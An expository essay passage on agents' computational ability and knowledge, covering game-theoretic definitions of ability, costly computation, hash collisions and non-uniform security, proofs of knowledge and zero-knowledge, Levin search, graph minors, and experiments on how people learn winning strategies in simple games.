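Almost all complexity theorists assume that P and NP are different, as Aaronson says in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* still described the question as unsolved at the end of November 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of AI results too dangerous to publish.

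### One program for all games, or one for each

Dima and Jamroga also define a weaker kind of ability, adaptive ability. An agent has it if each game in the family has its own winning program and all these programs run within the same time bound.

In the satisfiability games, the verifier has adaptive ability in linear time. Every winnable game has a short winning list of values, and a program can store that list, count how many variables have come up so far, and output the next value. But the verifier can't win all the winnable games with one polynomial-time program unless P = NP, because that program would have to compute a winning list from each formula.

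The two kinds of ability differ in the order of their quantifiers:

- *General:* there is a program that wins every game in the family.
- *Adaptive:* for every game in the family, there is a program that wins it.

As with *de re* and *de dicto* knowledge, we can use a table, this time with a row for each program and a column for each game. General ability requires one row that wins in every column, while adaptive ability requires only that every column have a winning row, possibly a different one for each. The verifier can read the formula and knows which game it is playing, so the columns here don't represent ignorance.

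Dima and Jamroga introduced adaptive ability with security in mind. A designer who rules out only general attacks may overlook an intruder who prepares a new attack each time the designer lengthens the keys. The time bound in adaptive ability covers running the finished attack but not preparing it. In the satisfiability games, the difficulty lies entirely in preparing the list, so adaptive ability alone is little help to a verifier who has to start from the formula.

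Their own name for general ability is "uniform" ability, which is a different use of the word from "uniform strategy". A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in states that look the same to the agent, while uniform ability requires the same program for every game in the family. An agent can have either without the other:

- The list "all true" is a uniform strategy in the example above, because the verifier declares the same values whichever clause the refuter picked. It doesn't give the verifier uniform ability, because it loses some of the other games.
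- "Declare whatever value makes the chosen clause true" is a single fast rule that wins every game. It is not a uniform strategy, because the verifier can't see the chosen clause.

### Programs that exist but that the agent doesn't have

Dima and Jamroga require only that a suitable program exist. They explicitly do not require the agent to be able to verify that the program wins or stays within the time bound. So if Bob knows only the slow way to compute Fibonacci numbers, he still counts as able to sweeten his coffee in linear time, although his own program may need billions of additions.

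The gap between having a winning strategy and knowing one therefore also arises for programs. There may be a fast program that wins, the agent may know that there is one, or the agent may know of a particular program that it is fast and wins. Aaronson reports the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program that could pass for a human in conversation might exist, but that finding it might take exponential resources.

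Adding the ordinary knowledge operator doesn't help, because whether a program wins a given family of games is a mathematical fact, and a logically omniscient agent knows all mathematical facts. If we use algorithmic knowledge instead, we have to ask which algorithm the agent has. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the problem with two programs, one that always answers "Yes" and one that always answers "No". The agent can run both, and one of them must give the right answer to whether the agent knows φ. But the agent doesn't have an algorithm for the question unless it knows which program to use.

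One solution is to include the algorithm that the agent actually uses in the description of the agent. This prevents a regress, but judging an agent's ability then requires knowing what program the agent has, or how it would get one, in addition to the game and a time bound.

An agent may have a winning program but be unable to establish that the program wins. Dima and Jamroga prove that no algorithm can always determine whether an agent has general ability in a given family of games. Their proof uses an agent that can only wait. For any Turing machine, they construct a family of games that each replay the start of the machine's run, with later games replaying more steps. The agent wins a game if the machine doesn't halt during the replay. Its only strategy, "always wait", is trivial to find and run, so the only difficulty is knowing whether it wins. The strategy wins every game exactly when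 the machine never halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every machine.

The problem is also undecidable for a team of two playing a single game, even if they may use only polynomial-time programs. The proof adapts a game by Dima and Ţiplea in which two players have to imitate a Turing machine step by step. If the machine never halts, the players can compute their moves in polynomial time by simulating it, so the time bound doesn't make the problem decidable.

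Dima and Jamroga identify some decidable cases, which they call "not extremely exciting". For one agent in one finite game, the question is decidable for any time bound that allows at least linear time, but only because such a bound doesn't affect whether the agent can win. If the agent can win at all, it can win with a fixed, finite amount of memory, and a program can carry out such a strategy in linear time. For some families of games with limited resources, it is enough to check the smallest game, because a strategy that wins there wins in all the others.

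### What a time bound means for a single game

Chess on the usual board is a single finite game, so a time bound does not rule out any strategy. A program could in principle contain a table with the best move for every position. The table would be astronomically large, but the program could always look up a move within some fixed number of steps. If White has a winning strategy, every player therefore has the ability to win as White within any of the usual time bounds.

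Complexity theorists deal with this by studying chess on boards of any size. Aaronson cites a 1981 paper in which Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that computing a perfect strategy for n × n chess takes time exponential in n. Like the PSPACE-hardness results for other games, this result describes how the work grows with board size and doesn't determine how much an 8 × 8 board requires.

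Aaronson lists this among the common criticisms of complexity theory. In his extreme examples, a running time of 1.00000001ⁿ is exponential and one of n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is polynomial, yet for n = 1,000 the first is about 1 and the second is a 1 followed by 30,000 zeros. He replies that such running times rarely come up, and that in practice polynomial time has usually meant "fast enough". That is a good reason to expect difficulty on large boards, but it doesn't establish what anyone can do on the ordinary one.

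For a single game, it is more informative to set a concrete limit and ask, for example, whether a program that fits on a particular computer and moves within three minutes can always force a win. Three minutes would be as arbitrary as ten symbols in a general definition of ability, but not for a player who has that computer and that much time.

### Putting a price on computation

Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, don't set a limit at all. A player may compute as much as it likes but has to pay for it. Their first example is a game for one player, who gets a random odd number with n binary digits and has three options:

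- Say whether the number is prime, and be right: win $2.
- Say whether the number is prime, and be wrong: lose $1,000.
- Decline to answer: win $1.

Traditional game theory treats computation as free, so the player should always work out the answer and collect $2. Dima and Jamroga's definition also implies that the player can always do so, because testing whether a number is prime takes only polynomial time, which is within the definition's bound. But the right answer pays only $1 more than declining, so the player should decline if working it out costs more than $1.

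Suppose that the number has 50 binary digits and the player has to work by hand. About one in 17 odd numbers of that size is prime, so always guessing "not prime" would lose more than $50 on average, and declining is the sensible choice. Halpern and Pass expect most people to decline once n is large, but under their payoffs this is wrong for very large n, because primes become rarer as numbers get longer. Beyond about 2,900 binary digits, fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, so guessing "not prime" without any calculation earns more than $1 on average.

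In the general version, each player chooses a program to play on its behalf. The payoff depends on what the programs do and on how complex they are, which may mean their running time, memory use or length. It may also depend on the other players' programs. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, give the example of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where a contestant who thinks longer is more likely to be right but may not be the first to press the buzzer.

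The cost can also include finding a program. A familiar strategy may have no cost, while searching for a better one does. This covers the case that Dima and Jamroga leave out, in which a fast program exists but the agent would have to look for it. The approach also works for a single finite game, since costs don't have to be asymptotic. But somebody has to set the costs, and the answer is about what is worth doing rather than what the agent can do.

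Some standard results of game theory no longer hold when players' payoffs depend on how much computation their strategies require. An ordinary finite game always has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player picks one of the three moves at random. Halpern and Pass subtract a small amount from the payoff of any player who randomises, on the grounds that people find it difficult. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move is then better than any random choice, because it wins at least as much on average and avoids the deduction. Both players would therefore have to use fixed moves in equilibrium. But every move loses to another, so at least one player would want to switch, and the game has no equilibrium.

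Other researchers limit which programs players may choose instead of lowering payoffs for the computation they use. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025), for example, allows only polynomial-time programs in games that use cryptography. Such limits can change the outcome of a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a known number of rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last one, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Aaronson describes Abraham Neyman's 1985 result that cooperation can be an equilibrium if neither player has enough memory to count the rounds.

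Both approaches leave open how a player finds the best program. If players have a fixed amount of memory, every strategy that one can use has a best reply that another could carry out, but it may be that no such player can work out what that reply is. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) shows that letting players use any program does not solve the problem. In many repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, there are programs against which a best reply exists but no program can carry one out, as with the winning strategy in Rabin's game.

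## Testing whether someone has a solution that is known to exist

For some widely used cryptographic systems, a fast program that breaks the system certainly exists. Cryptographers therefore cannot define a secure system as one that no fast program breaks, and they need to know whether anyone has such a program.

### Collisions have to exist

A hash function turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-1, a standard that the US agency NIST published in 1995, gives every message a hash of 160 bits (zeros and ones). A collision is a pair of different messages with the same hash. Software often signs the hash of a document instead of the document, so someone who had a collision between a harmless contract and a harmful one could get a signature on the first and attach it to the second.

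SHA-1 must have collisions, because there are 2¹⁶¹ strings of 161 bits but only 2¹⁶⁰ possible hashes, so at least two of the strings share a hash. Like Nash's proof for Hex, this argument shows that something exists without identifying it. A very short program that finds a collision must also exist, since it only has to print those two strings.

Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that the claim "no efficient program finds a collision in SHA-1" is therefore false. Cryptographers mean that no such program is "known to man", which doesn't look like a mathematical statement. The knowledge operator K doesn't help formalize this, because a logically omniscient agent knows every collision.

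The traditional solution is to replace the single function with a large family of functions, each with its own public key. Somebody picks a key at random, and the attacker's program has to find a collision for that key. A program with one collision written into it will usually fail. This is like moving from adaptive to general ability, because one program now has to work across the whole family. Rogaway objects that a keyed family no longer describes SHA-1. NIST never said that it had picked SHA-1 at random from a family, and codebreakers want a collision in the one function that NIST published.

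### Turning one attack into another

Rogaway keeps the single function and changes the theorems instead. A security theorem usually links an attack on a protocol to an attack on one of its components, and he distinguishes three ways of stating the link:

- *Existential:* if there is an effective attack on the protocol, there is an effective program for finding collisions.
- *Code-constructive:* if you know an effective attack on the protocol, you know an effective program for finding collisions.
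- *Black-box:* if you possess effective means of attacking the protocol, you possess effective means of finding collisions.

The existential version is trivially true for SHA-1, because a program for finding collisions exists whether or not there is an attack on the protocol. The other two versions are not trivial as long as the proof gives an explicit reduction, which is a procedure for converting an attack on the protocol into a way to find collisions. In the black-box version, you don't need to understand how your attack works. It could be carried out by a sealed device or, in Rogaway's example, a brain that happens to do the task well.

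Suppose a signature scheme can sign only strings of 160 bits. To sign a longer message, Alice hashes it and signs the hash. Now suppose you have a machine that forges her signatures. It asks for signatures on some messages of its choice, then outputs a new message with a valid signature. You can use it as follows:

1. Run the machine, get it the signatures it asks for, and keep a list of the messages and their hashes.
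2. When it outputs its forgery, hash the forged message.
3. If the hash is on your list, the forged message and the listed one are a collision.
4. If it isn't, the machine has produced a valid signature on a string that nobody signed, so it has broken the original scheme for short strings.

If the machine succeeds 60% of the time, the chances of the last two outcomes add up to 60%. Anyone with such a machine therefore has a way to find collisions or forge signatures on short strings in little more time than it takes to run the machine. If nobody can do either, nobody has such a machine.

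Rogaway never defines when a single hash function is secure, and he says that his approach gives no guidance on how to recognise a secure one. But the guarantee lasts until people find a collision. If that takes them a hundred years, the protocol is safe from this kind of forgery until then, provided that the short signatures are also secure.

### The first SHA-1 collision

SHA-1 was certain to have collisions when it was published in 1995, but nobody exhibited one until 2017. NIST deprecated the function in 2011 because researchers had found weaknesses in it. According to *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*, many companies were slow to replace it because finding an actual collision had seemed impractical.

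Stevens, Karpman and colleagues found the collision with 2⁶³ (about 9.2 quintillion) evaluations of SHA-1's basic step. They estimated that this would take 110 graphics processors a year, while a brute-force search would take 12 million processors the same time. Anyone can now write a short program that prints the collision by copying the two published files into it. That program existed as a mathematical object in 1995, but nobody was known to have it.

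Stevens and colleagues recommended replacing SHA-1 with SHA-256 or SHA-3. Collisions must also exist in SHA-256, because its hashes have only 256 bits. Calling such a function collision-resistant is a claim about what people have found so far. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* says of SHA-512, a related function, that no human being knows a program that outputs a collision, "at least so far as we know". The qualification is needed because someone could have found a collision and kept it secret.

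### Attacks that nobody can find

Encryption and signatures have this problem as well as hash functions. Bernstein and Lange (2013) show in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* that it affects their standard security definitions. These definitions measure a system's security by the fastest attack that exists, counting the time to run the attack but not the time to find it.

One of their examples is P-256, a NIST standard in which a public key is a point on a curve and the secret key is a number that produces this point. The usual attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Bernstein and Lange describe one that takes only about 2⁸⁶:

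1. In advance, take about 2⁸⁵ walks along the points of the curve, each about 2⁸⁵ steps long. Each step depends only on the current point, so two walks that meet stay together from then on. Store the point where each walk ends, and the number that produces it.
2. To attack a public key, start a new walk from a point computed from that key. The stored walks cover about 2¹⁷⁰ of the curve's 2²⁵⁶ points, so the new walk has a reasonable chance of meeting one of them within 2⁸⁵ steps.
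3. The two walks then end at the same stored point, and the number stored with it reveals the secret key. If the new walk misses, try another.

The preparation takes about 2¹⁷⁰ steps. Bernstein and Lange estimate that a 65-megawatt data centre could carry out 2⁸⁷ bit operations a year, so even at one operation per step it would need about 10²⁵ years. Even if the same table is used to attack 2⁴⁰ keys, the preparation still takes 2¹³⁰ steps per key, which is more than the usual attack takes.

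Bernstein and Lange conclude that users "have nothing to worry about", but that the definitions are wrong. By the standard definition, a system with a 2⁶⁰-step attack that takes 2³⁰⁰ steps to find is weaker than one with a 2⁷⁰-step attack that anyone can write down. A user who relied on this overly cautious definition would choose the second system, which is easier to break. Koblitz and Menezes (2013), in *Another look at non-uniformity*, also argue that practical security theorems should not use the non-uniform model.

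One remedy Bernstein and Lange recommend is to count an attack only if a small program can print it with a reasonable amount of computation. The program must be small so that it can't simply contain the attack, and the computation must be limited because even a short program could spend 2¹⁷⁰ steps computing the table. The same rule defines collision resistance for a single function, but only if its hashes are too long for the small program to contain a collision. They suggest hashes of about a megabyte. SHA-512's are far shorter, and Bernstein and Lange leave its case open.

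They also consider doing without a definition of security, as Rogaway's approach allows. A reduction is enough to show that one system is at least as hard to break as another. But without a definition, it is unclear what a comparison such as "P-256 is more secure than RSA-1024" means when no reduction connects the two systems.

### Extracting a secret from someone who has it

Bernstein and Lange's remedy concerns which attacks people could find, not whether a particular person has one. The simplest way to prove that you have a solution is to show it, but then everyone else has it too, which is a problem if the solution works like a password.

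In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed an alternative, the proof of knowledge. Bellare and Goldreich defined it precisely in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992). A prover claims to have a solution, and a verifier asks questions. The prover counts as knowing a solution if an efficient procedure, the knowledge extractor, could compute one by running the prover. Unlike the verifier, the extractor may return the prover to an earlier point in the conversation and ask a different question.

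A protocol by the German mathematician Claus Schnorr shows how this works. The example uses tiny numbers and arithmetic modulo 23, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The powers of 2 are then

2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1,

after which they repeat. There are eleven of them, so exponents count modulo 11. Alice's secret is 7, and her public value is 2⁷ = 13. The secret is the discrete logarithm of 13. With numbers this small anyone can read it off the list, but for suitable groups of realistic size nobody is known to have a fast method on an ordinary computer. To log in, Alice does the following:

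1. She picks a random exponent, say 3, and sends the commitment 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 4.
3. She multiplies the challenge by her secret and adds her random exponent. This gives 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, so she answers 9.
4. The verifier checks that 2⁹ equals 8 × 13⁴. Both are 6, so he accepts.

The extractor now takes Alice back to the moment after she sent 8, and sends the challenge 1 instead. She answers 3 + 1 × 7 = 10. The random exponent is the same in both answers, so it disappears when the extractor subtracts one from the other:

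(4 − 1) × secret = 9 − 10 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11.

The only number from 0 to 10 that satisfies this is 7, since 3 × 7 = 21 and 21 is 10 modulo 11.

The calculation works on anyone who can answer two different challenges to the same commitment, however they arrive at the answers. An impostor can always prepare for one challenge. If he guesses that it will be 4, he can choose the answer 9 and work out that the commitment must be 8. He then passes the test one time in eleven. Bellare and Goldreich call this chance the knowledge error. It is negligible in real systems because they have so many possible challenges.

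Their definition requires the extractor to find a solution in an average time of at most

(a polynomial in the length of the problem) / (p − κ),

where p is the prover's chance of convincing the verifier and κ is the knowledge error. The less often a prover succeeds, the longer extraction may take, but it must be possible whenever p is greater than κ. Some earlier definitions required nothing of provers whose success rate was too low. Bellare and Goldreich show that this causes trouble if, for example, Alice agrees to send Bob a solution only after he proves that he already has it.

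In Schnorr's protocol, proving that a solution exists would not distinguish Alice from an impostor. Every number in the list is a power of 2, so every possible public value has a discrete logarithm, and the verifier knows this before Alice logs in. Bellare and Goldreich discuss a similar login scheme in which the secret is a square root that everyone agrees exists. Because of such cases, their definition sets no condition for problems that have no solution.

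### Proving that a solution exists without revealing it

The conversation 8, 4, 9 doesn't help the verifier find Alice's secret, because he could have produced it alone, as the impostor did, by choosing 4 and 9 first and then calculating 8. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could have generated conversations like the real ones without the prover, using a program called a simulator. This simple simulator for Schnorr's protocol relies on the verifier picking his challenges at random, as he is supposed to.

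A real login is still convincing because Alice has to commit before she sees the challenge. Her secret stays safe because the verifier can't return her to the moment after she committed and send a different challenge. If she reused a random exponent in two logins with different challenges, he could calculate her secret just as the extractor does.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also settle whether a solution exists when this is in doubt. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) gives the example of 1,013,883,390,263,903, which is 32,722,259 × 30,984,517. Someone who knows these factors can prove that the number has a factor ending in 7 without revealing the factors.

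In *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, Yiting Wang (2020) describes an easier puzzle. A wants to convince B, who is colour-blind, that one of two balls is red and the other green, without revealing which is which. Suppose they agree that each ball is either red or green. B shows A one ball, hides both behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to switch them, and shows A a ball again. A says whether it is the same one. If the balls had the same colour, A could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, B is convinced that one of the balls is red, but he still can't pick it out. He knows this *de dicto*, without knowing of either ball that it is red. He learns nothing else, because he knew whether he had switched the balls and could have given A's answers himself.

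B lacks information about the colours, but the same method works when the verifier has all the information and lacks only the computation. In Wang's main example, the prover claims that renumbering the points in one network of numbered points turns it into another, and wants to keep the renumbering secret.

1. The prover renumbers the second network at random and shows the result.
2. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two original networks.
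3. The prover shows how to renumber the chosen network to get the result.

If the claim is false, the renumbered network can match at most one of the originals, so the prover fails at least half the time. If the claim is true, the verifier sees only a random renumbering of one network, which he could have made himself. After 20 successful rounds, he has good reason to believe the two networks match, but he has learned nothing about how to match them.

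Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson extended this to every problem in NP. *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* explains that their result assumes a secure form of bit commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* points out that any mathematical statement with a conventional proof then also has a zero-knowledge proof of comparable size. A mathematician could convince a colleague that a theorem has a proof without revealing any of the proof.

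Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009), in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, express this property in a logic of knowledge. As Wang explains, they count an agent as knowing a fact of this kind if the agent can generate a witness for it, such as the renumbering for two matching networks. Their condition, called relation hiding, is roughly this:

If the verifier can generate a witness with probability λ at some point in the conversation, he could have generated one with probability at least λ − ε before it began.

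Here ε is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the problem gets longer. The condition applies to true claims, to every verifier that runs in polynomial time, and to every relation whose witnesses a polynomial-time program can check. Halpern, Pass and Raman prove that a proof system is computationally zero-knowledge exactly when it satisfies this condition.

Suppose the verifier has a method for getting a witness out of a real conversation. Before the conversation, he can run the simulator and apply the method to its output instead. If this worked noticeably less often, he could tell simulated conversations from real ones, which zero knowledge rules out. A zero-knowledge proof can therefore give the verifier *de dicto* knowledge that a solution exists, or at least near-certainty, while leaving him no better able to produce one.

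### Whether extractability is *de re* knowledge

Extractability, unlike the idealised definition of knowledge, separates Alice from an impostor, as a definition of *de re* knowledge should. It also requires that somebody can get a solution from her, whereas algorithmic knowledge may require only that she recognise one. But extractability does not always match *de re* knowledge.

Suppose a robber types 23087 into every safe out of superstition, and one day tries a safe with that code. An extractor that ran him would get the right code, but he doesn't know that it is right. Alice, however, can check her secret by calculating 2⁷, and anyone who has a collision can check it by hashing both messages. Extractability therefore comes close to *de re* knowledge when solutions are easy to check, but not for a game like chess. An extractor could in principle recover a chess player's whole strategy by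 restarting the player and trying every possible reply, but even if the strategy were perfect, the player might not know that it was.

Extractability also ignores how long the prover takes. Bellare and Goldreich count each question to the prover as a single step, and they defend the consequence that a machine with no time limit may know things that would take others more than double exponential time to work out. This is reasonable for describing what such a machine can demonstrate, but as a test of ability it would count a chess player who needed a thousand years per move as knowing how to win. Limiting the prover's time as well as the extractor's avoids this problem.

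Someone who has a solution can still fail the test. For example, a person may know the combination to a safe and refuse to answer questions about it. Bellare and Goldreich intend their definition to cover only the knowledge that the prover demonstrates in the conversation. The extractor is also only a thought experiment when the prover is a person, because nobody can return a person to an earlier state of mind and ask a different question.

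Even a successful proof may not show who has the solution. Suppose Bob forwards the verifier's challenge to Alice, who thinks she is logging in herself, and then sends her answer back to the verifier. Bob gets in without knowing her secret. An extractor could recover the secret by restarting Bob and Alice together, but not by running Bob alone.

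## Getting from the knowledge that a strategy exists to one that can be used

The simplest way to find a winning strategy is to try everything. If wrong entries have no penalty except lost time, the person at the safe knows *de re* that typing every code in turn will open it. At five seconds an entry, the 100,000 codes take at most 500,000 seconds, or about six days. A ten-digit safe has 10 billion codes, which would take about 1,600 years to try. The person still knows that this strategy wins, but can't complete it in a lifetime.

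If one wrong entry locks the safe for good, searching for the code is not a workable plan. Many locks fall between these extremes. If a lock accepts ten entries before it shuts permanently, someone who types ten different codes at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it. Other locks double the wait after each error instead of shutting permanently. If the first wait is one second, the thirtieth is about 17 years.

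Before a board game starts, a player can analyse wrong moves without risking a loss. Zermelo's method of labelling every position is an exhaustive search of this kind, and so is trying every list of values in the satisfiability game. With 100 variables, a computer checking a billion lists a second could need about 40 trillion years.

A searcher also has to recognise success. The safe's door opens when the combination is right, and anyone can check whether a list of values makes a formula true. In Rabin's three-move game, player II can't search for a winning reply this way, because no program can confirm, for every number outside the set G, that it is outside.

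### Running every program at once

When answers are easy to check, there is a search procedure that is in one sense as fast as any possible method. *The New AI* traces it to a two-page paper published in 1973 by the mathematician Leonid Levin. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two programs, when nobody knows which is faster on a given problem. Running both in parallel until either produces the answer takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

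Levin's procedure does the same with all programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal shares of the computer's time. A program that is l bits long gets a share of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves the share. The programs must be written in a code where no program is the beginning of another, such as 0, 10, 110 and 111. The shares then add up to at most 1. For these four programs, they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

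An ordinary computer does one thing at a time, so *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sets the procedure out in rounds:

1. Start with a small budget of t steps.
2. Run each program of length l for t/2ˡ steps, leaving out programs too long to get even one step.
3. If a program produces an answer, check it. If the answer is right, stop.
4. Otherwise double t and go back to step 2.

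Suppose some program is 10 bits long and solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. It gets 1/1,024 of each budget, so it finishes once the budget reaches 1,048,576 steps. All the earlier rounds together take no more steps than the last, so the whole search takes at most about 2.1 million steps.

In general, Levin search is slower than any given program by a factor of about 2ˡ, where l is that program's length. Computer scientists call the procedure optimal because this factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem. But most useful programs are much longer than 100 bits, and even at 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word in a text file, the factor is about 10³⁰. If a program of that length solves a problem in a microsecond, Levin search might take 40 million billion years.

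Levin search answers a question about ability in Dima and Jamroga's sense, because their definition ignores constant factors. If P = NP, some program finds a winning list for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time. Levin search is slower only by a constant factor, so it also runs in polynomial time. An exhaustive search run alongside it makes it stop on unsatisfiable formulas. The verifier can therefore name a particular program and know that it wins all the winnable satisfiability games in polynomial time if any program does. Similarly, Dotty in the room with one door knows what to do if anything will work.

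In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin himself criticizes this concept of an optimal algorithm for ignoring constant factors "completely". He thinks people must have "quite efficient and quite universal guessing algorithms" built in, since they do solve hard problems. He also asks whether, for every program that solves a problem like satisfiability, there is another program that is ten times as fast on infinitely many inputs.

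Levin search can be very slow, but the order in which it tries answers is useful. It favours answers that a short program can produce quickly, even if the answers themselves are long. On a ten-digit safe, it would reach 7777777777 long before a typical random code, while counting up from zero would take more than 1,200 years to reach it. This order helps if the banker picks codes with a simple pattern, but not if the banker picks them at random.

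The computer scientist Marcus Hutter found a way to avoid the huge factor. His procedure in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* searches for a mathematical proof that some program solves the problem within a certain time. On large enough problems, it is at most five times slower than the fastest program that has such a proof. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes how the procedure alternates between searching for proofs, estimating running times and running the best program found so far. The procedure doesn't need to check answers, because the proof guarantees that they are right.

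Searching for the proof adds a delay that doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes this delay as an even larger constant than the one it replaces. The procedure also misses any fast program that has no proof of its speed and correctness.

### A fast algorithm that nobody can write down

Mathematicians sometimes prove that a fast algorithm exists without finding it. The best-known cases concern graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph H is a minor of a graph G if one can turn G into H by deleting points and lines, and by shrinking lines until their ends merge. A class of graphs is minor-closed if it contains every minor of each of its graphs. For example, the graphs that one can draw on paper without lines crossing form a minor-closed class, because deleting or shrinking a line never creates a crossing.

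These graphs also have a simple test. A graph belongs to the class if it contains neither of two forbidden minors: five points all joined to each other, or three points each joined to the same three other points. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that every minor-closed class has a finite list of forbidden minors, as *Efficient Graph Minors Theory and Parameterized Algorithms for (Planar) Disjoint Paths* (2020) explains. They also found a fast way to test whether a graph contains any given minor. So every minor-closed class has a fast membership test, which checks the graph for each forbidden minor on the list.

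The proof doesn't give the list or its length. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Michael Fellows and Michael Langston drew attention to what this means for graphs that can be built in space from bendable wire without any closed loop forming a knot. This class is minor-closed, so a fast test for membership exists, but at the time nobody knew any test, even a slow one. Fellows and Langston knew *de dicto* that some program would work, but could not identify one.

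Later research has made the tests faster without finding the missing lists. Robertson and Seymour's test for a single minor takes time proportional to n³ for a graph with n points, and others reduced this to n². *Minor Containment and Disjoint Paths in almost-linear time* (2024) reduces it to n^(1+o(1)), which is slightly more than proportional to n. These figures leave out a factor that depends on the minor and may be enormous. The 2024 result implies that every minor-closed class has a membership test that runs in almost linear time, even if nobody knows its forbidden minors.

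Levin search does not solve this problem directly, because it cannot check a bare "yes" or "no". But there is often checkable evidence that a graph belongs to a class, such as a drawing without crossings for a planar graph. Fellows and Langston later used such evidence to construct explicit algorithms for most of the applications then known. Their method starts with an incomplete list of forbidden minors. If a graph contains none of the minors on the list, the program tries to construct the evidence. If that fails, it looks for more forbidden minors and tries again. Since the full list is finite, the program extends its list only finitely many times, even though nobody may ever know that the list is complete.

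### Finding the winning rule by playing

People often learn a winning strategy by playing the game. In the Game of 21, two players take turns adding 1 or 2 to a total that starts at zero, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning strategy is to move to a multiple of 3 whenever possible. If a player reaches 18, the opponent must move to 19 or 20, and the player can then reach 21. In the same way, a player who reaches 15 can reach 18 on the next turn, and so on back to 3. The second player can always reach 3 and so can force a win.

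*Epiphany in the Game of 21* (Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler, 2010) tested whether people find this rule. *How and when we develop our strategic reasoning* (2021), a blog post by an economics teacher, reports the design and results. Of the 72 subjects, 42 played five rounds of the Game of 21 and then five of the shorter Game of 6, while the other 30 played the shorter game first. The researchers counted how often the second player made every move correctly.

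In the Game of 21, this happened in 49 of 179 games, or 27%. Only 2 of the 20 second players who started with the long game were perfect in the first round. Practice on the short game helped, as second players who had already played it were perfect in 37% of long games, compared with 21% for those who had not.

A perfect long game is fairly good evidence that the player knows the rule. Someone who chose at random until the last move would get all six earlier choices right only once in 64 games on average. In the Game of 6, the same player would play perfectly half the time, so a single win there is weak evidence that the player knows the rule.

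In *Experience and insight in the Race game*, Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010) gave people more time to learn. Two players take turns moving a marker one to three places, starting from position 1, and whoever gets it to position 15 wins. The winning rule is to move to 3, 7 or 11 whenever possible. In the main experiment, each of the 72 subjects stayed with one opponent for all 20 rounds. Whoever won more rounds got $20 and the other got nothing. If they tied, each got $4.

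A player who moves at random from a winning position makes a mistake two times in three. The subjects did little better on the first move of the first round, when they made a mistake 59% of the time. The table shows how they improved.

| Moving from | Winning move | Errors, rounds 1–10 | Errors, rounds 11–20 | Average round of last error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | to 3 | 52% | 12% | 8.1 |
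| 4, 5 or 6 | to 7 | 34% | 4% | 4.7 |
| 8, 9 or 10 | to 11 | 9% | 1% | 1.4 |
| 12, 13 or 14 | to 15 | 0% | 0% | no errors |

The subjects learned the rule backwards from the end of the game. In the last round they made one error in 145 moves from winning positions, and afterwards all of them described the winning strategy correctly. Some may have copied the strategy from their partner, since a player who keeps losing to the moves 3, 7 and 11 can start making them.

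To find out how people discover the rule, Gneezy and colleagues asked another 16 subjects to think aloud during ten rounds. One worked out the whole strategy before the first move by reasoning back from 15. The others began by looking ahead from the current position and soon lost track of the possibilities. Some ignored replies that would stop them from winning and assumed that the opponent would make a helpful move. Their breakthrough came when the marker reached 11 and they saw that whoever had to move from there would lose. All 16 eventually recognised that 11 and 7 were losing positions for the player to move, but four never said that 3 was one too.

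Even subjects who had found the rule kept repeating the reasoning behind it. In the main experiment, subjects who had stopped making mistakes still took 6.6 seconds to move from 8, 9 or 10, but only 4 seconds from 12, 13 or 14. Gneezy and colleagues suggest that they were not yet certain of the earlier steps and checked them each time, which a logically omniscient agent would have no reason to do.

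The subjects learned a method more general than a list of numbers, which was to count back from the end in steps one larger than the longest move. Afterwards, 52 of them played ten rounds of a game that ends at 17 and allows moves of up to four places, where the winning moves are to 2, 7 and 12. Anyone who still moved to 3 or 11 would give the opponent a winning position. In the first five rounds, their error rate from the earliest positions was 33%, compared with 52% in the first ten rounds of the original game, even though a random move would now be wrong three times in four. Nobody made errors after the sixth round.

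Dufwenberg and colleagues emphasise the moment when a player realises that the game has a solution. Practice on a simpler game can make this happen sooner. Gneezy and colleagues reply that a long game already contains simpler ones. For example, the race from position 11 is a short game that anyone can analyse, and each round ends with such a game. This explains why people can learn the race game by losing at it. Learning a winning strategy this way is less promising in chess, where the endings are far more varied and no one has found a short rule that covers them.

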